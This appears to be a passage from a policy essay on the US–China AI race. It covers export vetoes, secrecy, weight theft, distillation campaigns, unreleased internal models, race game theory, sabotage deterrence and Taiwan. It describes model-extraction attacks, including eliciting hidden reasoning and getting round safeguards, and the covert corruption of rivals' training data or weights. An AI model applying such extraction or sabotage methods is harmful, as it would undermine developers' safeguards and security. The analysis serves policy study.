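That danger is real, but a veto falls short of dominance. The US government did not take Anthropic's weights in June, direct its training or gain any power over Moonshot's models. By pimpale's test, a dominant actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, and the government can do this, at most, to American companies. It has gained a say in who gets their models and when. If one of those companies approached a decisive lead, the government would be well placed to share in it,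 and the dominant developer would probably be a partnership of the two. Courts and Congress could check that partnership more easily if the rules for using the veto were public.

### How allies and competitors reacted

The June order made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately pulled a "kill switch" on Europe, since the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. American users lost the models too, which supports Christakis on the motive, but European hospitals and banks face the same risk of losing access whatever the motive was.

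The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both launches as responses to the ban. The advertising surely was, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so the ban can have affected only the timing and the advertising.

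It is harder to say how many customers left. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, but looking doesn't commit them to switching, and the best American models are still ahead. Froman describes a choice between models that customers could lose at any time and slightly less advanced alternatives, largely Chinese. Many customers will probably use both, and keep an open-weight model ready in case they lose access to the American one. If they do, American companies will lose more business each time Washington uses the veto, and its leverage will shrink.

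### China's controls on its own models

That fallback depends on China continuing to release its models. Since 2023, China has required developers of generative AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models filed by the end of 2025. Compliance Week notes that Beijing could extend this domestic review to exports with only a few additions.

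The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed new limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control (Webster, 2026). Some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

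On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access over the internet. This is almost the reverse of the June directive, which cut off online users. Under the Chinese proposal, a company in Brazil could send prompts to a model on a server in China, but the developer might need permission to let the company run the same model in São Paulo.

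A Chinese developer can cut off online users whenever Beijing tells it to, but nobody can recall weights that a customer has already downloaded. Strict enforcement would therefore make foreign users more dependent on Beijing by pushing them towards online access.

So far Beijing seems to want to require permission but grant it easily. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week of the proposal. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which also assured companies that they could keep selling "as usual". Two approvals are little evidence of how officials would treat a model with hacking skills like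 those of Mythos.

If Beijing did stop the release of China's best model weights, countries without a leading developer would lose the most. They could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every year. American companies would face less competition abroad, and Washington would have more leverage if it threatened to withdraw American models.

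## How secrecy protects a lead and how knowledge gets out

A government can forbid a company to sell its best model abroad, but it takes secrecy to keep competitors from learning how the company built it. In the lead formula, secrecy increases t, the time by which the follower's algorithms trail the leader's.

### What developers keep secret

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a rival could steal, because whoever has them can run the model immediately and build on it. Developers protect them mainly by encrypting them and letting few employees near the servers that hold them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, so copying them out is difficult but possible. Weights can stay secret for years, but they lose most of their strategic value once competitors have equally good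 models. Chinese developers have taken about seven months on average to match leading models.

Algorithms and training methods are harder to contain. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, points out that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence. Companies protect such secrets by not publishing them, making staff sign confidentiality agreements and telling only the people who need to know. The secrets probably last months more often than years, although the evidence is thin.

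A developer can also hide that its AI has a particular capability, just by keeping outsiders away from the model and its own staff quiet. Governments have kept capabilities secret for decades. Britain did not reveal until 1974 that it had broken Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. A company that needs customers and investors has good reasons to disclose what it can do much sooner. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that this partial secrecy has a drawback, because China cannot try Mythos and would have to steal the model to find out what it can do.

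Plans are the fourth kind of secret, kept by executives and, if the government is a customer or partner, by officials. A plan to train a much larger model rarely stays hidden for more than a year or two, because the developer needs land, permits and a lot of electricity, and a listed company has to tell its investors about large commitments. A plan to keep the finished model for internal use leaves no such traces.

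### What the law protects

American trade secret law covers weights, training methods and datasets. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue a thief, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, with heavier penalties if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in the first American economic espionage case about AI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Ding had taken more than 1,000 files on Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. But trade secret law does not protect against a competitor who has the same idea independently.

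Classification gives stronger protection because it can make disclosure a crime even when nobody profits from it. It applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The government's benchmark of AI hacking ability is classified, and so is some work that developers do for the military. A method that a company invents with its own money for its own products is not classified, even if it is dangerous.

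Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Each order lasts a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. The act could apply to an AI invention, but a developer can avoid it by not seeking a patent. Many developers would prefer not to seek one because a patent would reveal the method to competitors.

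The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the US government used the rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, though the author had relied on unclassified sources. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. The rule could cover an AI model's answer that described a bomb design, but it does not cover AI research.

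Some proposals would extend government secrecy further. In his *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner predicts a national AI project whose researchers would work in secure government facilities, where their methods would be classified. A born-secret rule for AI would be much harder to enforce than the nuclear one, because thousands of people in many countries already do this research for private employers. Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that copy American models by distillation. A House committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, but Lohn doubts that it is strong enough to deter model theft.

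### Publication, staff and rediscovery

AI methods once spread mainly through publication. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method. Chinese developers have since become more open than American ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published an account of how it trained the model. American developers can read such papers while keeping their own methods private, so publication now probably helps the leader more than it used to.

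People carry secrets when they change jobs. California does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a researcher can move from one leading developer to another within days. The researcher may not take files or disclose specific secrets, but will still remember which experiments failed. These moves probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help China, since far more researchers move between American companies than leave for China. Lohn says that Beijing has used both rewards and coercion to bring scientists home, and that American policies have helped it by driving away foreign researchers.

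Practical know-how is the hardest part of a secret to copy. Lohn gives the example of an EUV machine, which a rival would struggle to build even from stolen designs and struggle more to keep running, because the necessary experience is in the heads of ASML's engineers. But companies are now writing such experience down so that AI agents can use it, and a thief can take those files like any others.

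Rivals may also discover the same thing independently, and the time this takes varies widely, as two cases from cryptography show. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised what is now called RSA encryption. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the method independently by 1977, about four years after Cocks. IBM researchers discovered another technique, differential cryptanalysis, in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Academics did not publish it until around 1990, about sixteen years later.

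Recent AI secrets seem to have lasted much less time. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It hid the model's detailed reasoning, but competitors now knew that such a model was possible, which helped them see where to look. DeepSeek's R1 had similar abilities four months later. DeepSeek may not have worked out the method entirely on its own, because OpenAI told the House committee that R1's reasoning resembled that of its own models and that DeepSeek's employees had got round its safeguards to extract it.

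### Theft

The known thefts suggest that every part of AI development is exposed. Toner lists Ding's theft of Google's hardware secrets, a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages that revealed information about how the company develops its technology, and an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. The Mercor hackers took four terabytes. None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model, but a skilled intelligence service might steal weights without anyone finding out.

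RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 can stop routine operations by the most capable states. Only level 5 would withstand an operation that such a state made a top priority. Toner summarises RAND as finding that many improvements could be made immediately, and that resisting more sophisticated attackers would require large investments over the longer term.

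If China's leaders believed that an American developer was close to a decisive advantage, that developer's model weights would be a top-priority target. The developer would then need level 5 security when it had the most reason to hurry. Lohn adds that AI companies are often young, have little experience of serious espionage and make their money by giving millions of people access to their technology.

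However, China's motives for theft are mixed. Lohn thinks China is competing mainly to spread cheap models that are good enough for most users. It has also kept American models and many American chips out of its market. These choices suggest that self-reliance sometimes matters more to China than having the best AI right away.

The value of a theft depends partly on hardware. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of little use without access to a foundry such as TSMC, but stolen model weights work on any large enough cluster of suitable chips. Stealing weights lets the thief catch up once, but the leader can pull ahead again with its next model. A spy who keeps passing on training methods could do more lasting damage to the lead.

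Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was also among the most frequent events in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) bases this finding on 43 games played from 2020 to 2024, in which several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. The games are better evidence of what informed players would try than of what real spies could achieve.

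### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The technique is often legitimate. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity.

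CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (small pieces of text). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. CNAS argues that even a third of the total would far exceed that, but the three companies did not take equal shares. If all exchanges were about equally long, MiniMax got 120 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. The detected campaign could therefore have mattered a great deal to MiniMax and much less to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have had other sources that Anthropic did not see.

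Nobody outside these companies knows how much the data improved their models. According to CNAS, testing this directly would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding, perhaps because these are probably easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put more effort into them for their commercial value. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on American models, but it is not a neutral judge, since it competes with them and has long supported chip controls. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

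Toner's view is more convincing. Distillation can provide training data and let a developer shorten or skip some stages of its work, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a good base model of its own. Distillation does reduce the number of chips it needs, because the American company's hardware generates the data. Once one Chinese developer has published the weights of an improved model, others can distil that model freely.

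American developers have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 12 to 33 billion tokens, still more than R1's fine-tuning set, while a 99% cut would have left it with only 1 to 3 billion.

OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working that users normally don't see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that extracted this reasoning by manipulating the models rather than breaking into stored data. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's own test of its defences, attempts to extract reasoning from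 earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test covers only attacks that OpenAI thought of, and distillers have adapted before. O'Shei also objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong.

Defences against distillation show early signs of an effect in China. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 both to these defences and to the November rule on remote access to chips. The model was due that month and may not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The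 Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It is unclear from these delays how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, because Moonshot's forecast is about chips and the two measures took effect within weeks of each other.

Washington has been slower to act than the companies. In an April memorandum, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In October Zhou (2026) found that the administration had still not listed any company over distillation, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight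 Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

The law is also unclear. Lohn is not certain that distillation violates American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that courts have not yet decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and recommends the Entity List and sanctions because they avoid that question. It also acknowledges the counterargument that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission.

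### Whom secrecy favours

Secrecy usually favours the developer with the most to hide, but it also cuts that developer off from everyone else's ideas. Suppose the leader produces 30 of every 100 new ideas in AI research and five rivals produce 14 each. If nobody rediscovers or steals anything, they have the following numbers of ideas to work with:

| Who keeps secrets | Ideas available to the leader | Ideas available to each rival |
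|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader | 100 | 70 |
| Everyone | 30 | 14 |

The leader does best when it hides its work and its rivals don't. If its rivals respond by hiding their work too, the leader has more than twice as many ideas as any one of them, but it loses 70% of the ideas it could have used. It would then take longer to reach any dangerous capability, and might never reach one that required ideas several developers had found separately. Secrecy between companies therefore makes dominance harder, since no project can pool all the world's ideas. A government that merged its country's developers into one secret project would remove much of this obstacle.

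Rediscovery reduces both effects. Suppose ten groups are looking for an idea that the leader has hidden, and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any month. On average, one of them will find it after two and a half months. If that group publishes, the follower's algorithms are only that far behind, which adds little more than a month to the lead in the earlier worked example. If each group's monthly chance is only 0.5%, the average wait is about 20 months, which adds ten months to the lead.

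The result also depends on whether the group that finds the idea publishes it. If every group keeps its discoveries secret, the follower has to find even the easy idea itself, which takes 20 months on average instead of two and a half. Open publication by developers such as DeepSeek therefore limits how long an American secret remains useful, even if the follower never rediscovers anything.

Secrecy has little effect unless ideas are hard to find. It then slows every developer, but on balance it favours the leader, because it widens the leader's advantage over each rival and dominance depends on that advantage. The main exception is a breakthrough that needs hard-to-find ideas from several developers.

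As AI takes over more research, the leader's advantage may grow. Its share of new ideas would increase, and departing staff would take fewer of them with them when they left. But rivals with capable AI of their own would also rediscover ideas faster, so the leader would gain most if its AI were far better than theirs.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid distillation altogether by not releasing a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

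An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow for more security work. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that much stronger internal models exist. The sources are anonymous, but some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

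Developers appear to hold these models back mainly for safety, but the effect on competitors is much the same as if the motive were secrecy. Competitors cannot distil or test the models, and they learn less about which methods work. Developers can still use the models for their own research. They lose the revenue from selling them, though Mills mentions that companies could offer products built on such a model without giving customers the model itself.

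If the leading developer stops releasing models, outsiders lose their usual way of measuring its lead, which is to compare public models. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the releases stop and continues at its old pace. After seven months, the follower's newest model would match the leader's last public one on benchmarks. After a year, the follower would seem to be five months ahead. But the leader's internal models would still be at least seven months ahead of the follower's, and probably more, since the follower could no longer learn from new releases.

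Outsiders have only partial evidence of a developer's capabilities. Satellite images and electricity use can help them estimate how many chips it has, but don't reveal its algorithms. A published proof produced by an internal model shows that the model succeeded once, but not how often it fails or what else it can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their games that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on.

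A developer could let others measure its lead without giving away its methods. Toner recommends that companies disclose their models' test results and how much they use AI to automate their own research, and notes that this information overlaps little with their trade secrets. Companies could give the most sensitive parts only to the government, or to an auditor working on their premises under a confidentiality agreement. METR's review of Anthropic came close to this arrangement, except that redactions kept outsiders from checking its main conclusion.

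## How rivals react to hidden progress and a growing gap

When a developer keeps its best models to itself, its rivals have to guess how far ahead it is. Rivals that underestimate the lead may relax, while those that overestimate it may cut corners to catch up or try to stop the leader by force. Game theorists have studied when it is safer for rivals to know the size of the lead and when it is safer for them not to.

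### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

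A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

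- If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/2e.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader wins with s = Δ/e, where Δ is the difference between the two.

In each case s cannot exceed 1. The third rule holds because the follower can overtake only by accepting a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. At e = 1, losing is worth nothing to the follower, so it would accept any safety level above zero to win. The leader is therefore secure only once its own safety level has fallen to Δ.

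Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with μ = 2. If neither knows either capability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the risk is 10% when each knows only its own capability and zero when both are public, because the follower cannot win even without precautions.

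Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but a company that tests its own systems every day can hardly be ignorant of their capability. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and neither is always safer. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means every team is weak, whereas when everything is public, two teams with similar capability are enough to make the risk high.

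More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row rises to 80%. Merging projects would reduce the danger, but it would also leave fewer developers able to check the largest one.

### Luck, openness and warnings

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number m called decisiveness. A state that performs 0.2 better than its rival wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20. Training a larger version of a known model is probably closer to an m of 20, and searching for a new method closer to an m of 1.

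Openness is safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because two states that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety only if a small cut is likely to bring victory. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is safer until m, which rises as luck matters less, reaches about 6. Above that, private knowledge is safer, but openness need not add much risk. With no luck at all, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% in that example under both conditions.

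Hidden weakness can also start a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a case in which private information and an apparently large gap led to a dangerous race. Their historical cases illustrate their model but don't test it. They have only one case for each combination of gap size and type of information, and they count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race, although South Africa was not close behind either superpower.

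Openness about methods, unlike openness about capabilities, changes the gap itself. Bostrom warned that sharing source code and science could make the competition so close that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. He was more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals. In the example of the bitter rivals, if a leak reduces Δ from 0.8 to 0.3 and both rivals know it, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 70%.

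A developer may also reveal its progress without meaning to. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can patch their software, but a rival learns that the developer probably has an advanced model. Advanced developers have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

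In Ding's main numerical example, 18% of advanced developers with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident. If a larger outside reward leads more developers to publish, the rival speeds up every time and the warnings do more harm than good. With a confidential channel to defenders, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings, and the safety gain is more than six times as large. The inputs are invented, but the advice to offer a confidential channel does not depend on their exact size, as long as the rival believes it can still catch up. News of further progress would discourage a rival that thought the lead was insurmountable.

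A rumour of a breakthrough can be enough to make a rival start work on the same problem. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos changed OpenAI's release schedule.

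Secrecy about capabilities therefore lowers the danger when rivals are close and hostile and a small cut in safety could decide the race. It raises the danger when the follower would stop competing if it knew how wide the gap was, or when the follower imagines a lead that does not exist. Secrecy about methods lowers the danger in these models as long as it keeps the leader comfortably ahead. But only disasters count as failures in these models, so a safe victory that leaves one state in control of all the others counts as a success. This makes a wide gap look better than it would to the follower.

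### When the follower expects to lose for good

A developer with a secure seven-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still be four months ahead. Whether the follower takes risks during that time depends on how hostile and capable it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, since a bitter enemy that expects to lose everything has little reason to be careful.

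A rival might also attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if China could spy on a US project to build superintelligence, it could copy the results and keep up. If it could not, it might strike data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. They see three ways to avoid both outcomes. China might not grasp what was at stake, but that would remove much of the reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. China might think it could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

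In the role-playing games studied by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players often formed blocs along national lines, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The organisers became more worried about war as they watched. But they had designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players did not face the real consequences of starting a war.

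Real governments have been more cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that either country would go to war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The paper adds that a government might accept the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was improving itself at a runaway pace.

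### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a lead becomes decisive, usually by means short of war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. MAIM could limit dominance even when the gap is wide, because a follower can sabotage the leader's AI without having an equally good one.

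Sabotage can escalate in steps. Spies first find out where the project is and how it works. Insiders or hackers can then corrupt its training data or weights without anyone noticing. If that fails, the attacker can openly disable cooling systems or power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence is difficult. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building one above ground and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers could still get in.

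For MAIM to work, rivals must be able to find a dangerous project, tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI, and judge how close it is to success. Each side must also know that the other is ready to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could spy on most AI companies through a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

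Rivals would have difficulty observing all this. The same data centre can serve customers during the day and train a new model at night. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR remained very unsure how much AI had sped up the company's research, and a foreign spy would have to reach a firmer conclusion without that help. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress to superhuman science takes only about three months, so a two-month delay in intelligence reports would leave a rival about one month to act.

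Sabotage may also achieve too little. If an attack set the leader back three months when it was seven months ahead, it would still be four months ahead. The follower would need repeated successful attacks to catch up, but the leader would have backups of its weights and better security after the first one.

Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise an attack, but a developer that blames a software bug for the failure will try again. It might also mistake a real bug for an attack by a foreign power and retaliate. An attacker that announces the sabotage deters more clearly but is more likely to start a war.

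The leader can use sabotage as well. The large American lead over Kimi K3 in hacking tests suggests that a leader in AI might be better than the follower at both attack and defence, in which case MAIM would protect the leader's position. MAIM limits dominance only if the follower can still do serious damage, most credibly with missiles, and a state that has to rely on missiles is close to the war it wanted to avoid. Deterrence through cyberattacks alone probably weakens as the gap grows.

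### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC's factories in Taiwan are the most vulnerable part of the American lead, because China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A blockade of the island or an attack on the factories would stop new chips from reaching American data centres, even if China did not attack the United States directly.

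A country that depends on TSMC's chips would hurt itself by destroying the company's factories. The more thoroughly US export controls cut China off from those chips, the less China would lose by doing so. China still uses many Nvidia chips, though, and a war would bring sanctions and harm it much more than losing chips would.

Losing the factories would also close the gap slowly, because American developers would keep the chips they already have. If they had ten times as much computing power as China and could add none, while China tripled its own every year, China would still need more than two years to catch up. It is unlikely to grow that fast without foreign chips. Attacking Taiwan would therefore be of little use to China if its leaders feared a decisive American advantage within a year, though it could help if they expected a longer race. In the games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues,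 players sometimes used force over Taiwan, but the loss of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more advanced chips in the United States. That would protect the American supply but also remove one of China's few means of slowing the leader. While the new factories were being built, China might see a last chance to act.

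### Reassuring a rival

The leader could instead try to convince the follower that it has nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

Partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a preventive attack would certainly work and would do the follower 15% as much harm as losing its independence. The follower should then attack if it puts the chance of losing its independence above 15%. For it to lose its independence, a decisive advantage must be possible, the United States must be on course for one, and the United States must be willing to use it against the follower. If the follower puts these chances at 80%, 80% and 40%, the combined chance is about 26%, and it attacks. If American promises halve the last figure, the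 combined chance is about 13%, and it waits. If the follower expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance does not have to last for ever.

The difficulty is making the promise believable. A signal is credible if a state with bad intentions would not find it worth sending. One method is to tie one's own hands, for instance with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Suppose the United States would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking the promise and gain 5 from aggression. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word. But if powerful AI raises the gain to 500, the promise is no longer credible, because an aggressive government would willingly make it while waiting for the AI to be ready. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

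They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions can change. A sincere president may be followed by an insincere one, and power may change what leaders want. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

A stronger method, called a foreclosure guarantee, is a step that makes it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten the other country later. If it worked, it would solve both problems, because neither the temptation nor the next president's intentions would matter. But the leader would have to give up part of its advantage, and the follower would need a way to verify that it had. Some of the proposed methods depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

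After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A US government with no plan for dominance might therefore have to reassure China about models that it did not own and perhaps had not seen.

### The case for mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue that neither country should try to build superintelligence first. People who favour a race assume the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the race could provoke a war, a system that escaped human control would be more dangerous than any army, and whoever controlled a safe one could overpower their own country's institutions.

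They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if the other does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward is 9 points instead of 2, the country does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Above 10 points, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks its engineers can control superintelligence, and that its rival will not dare to attack, might well put the reward above 10.

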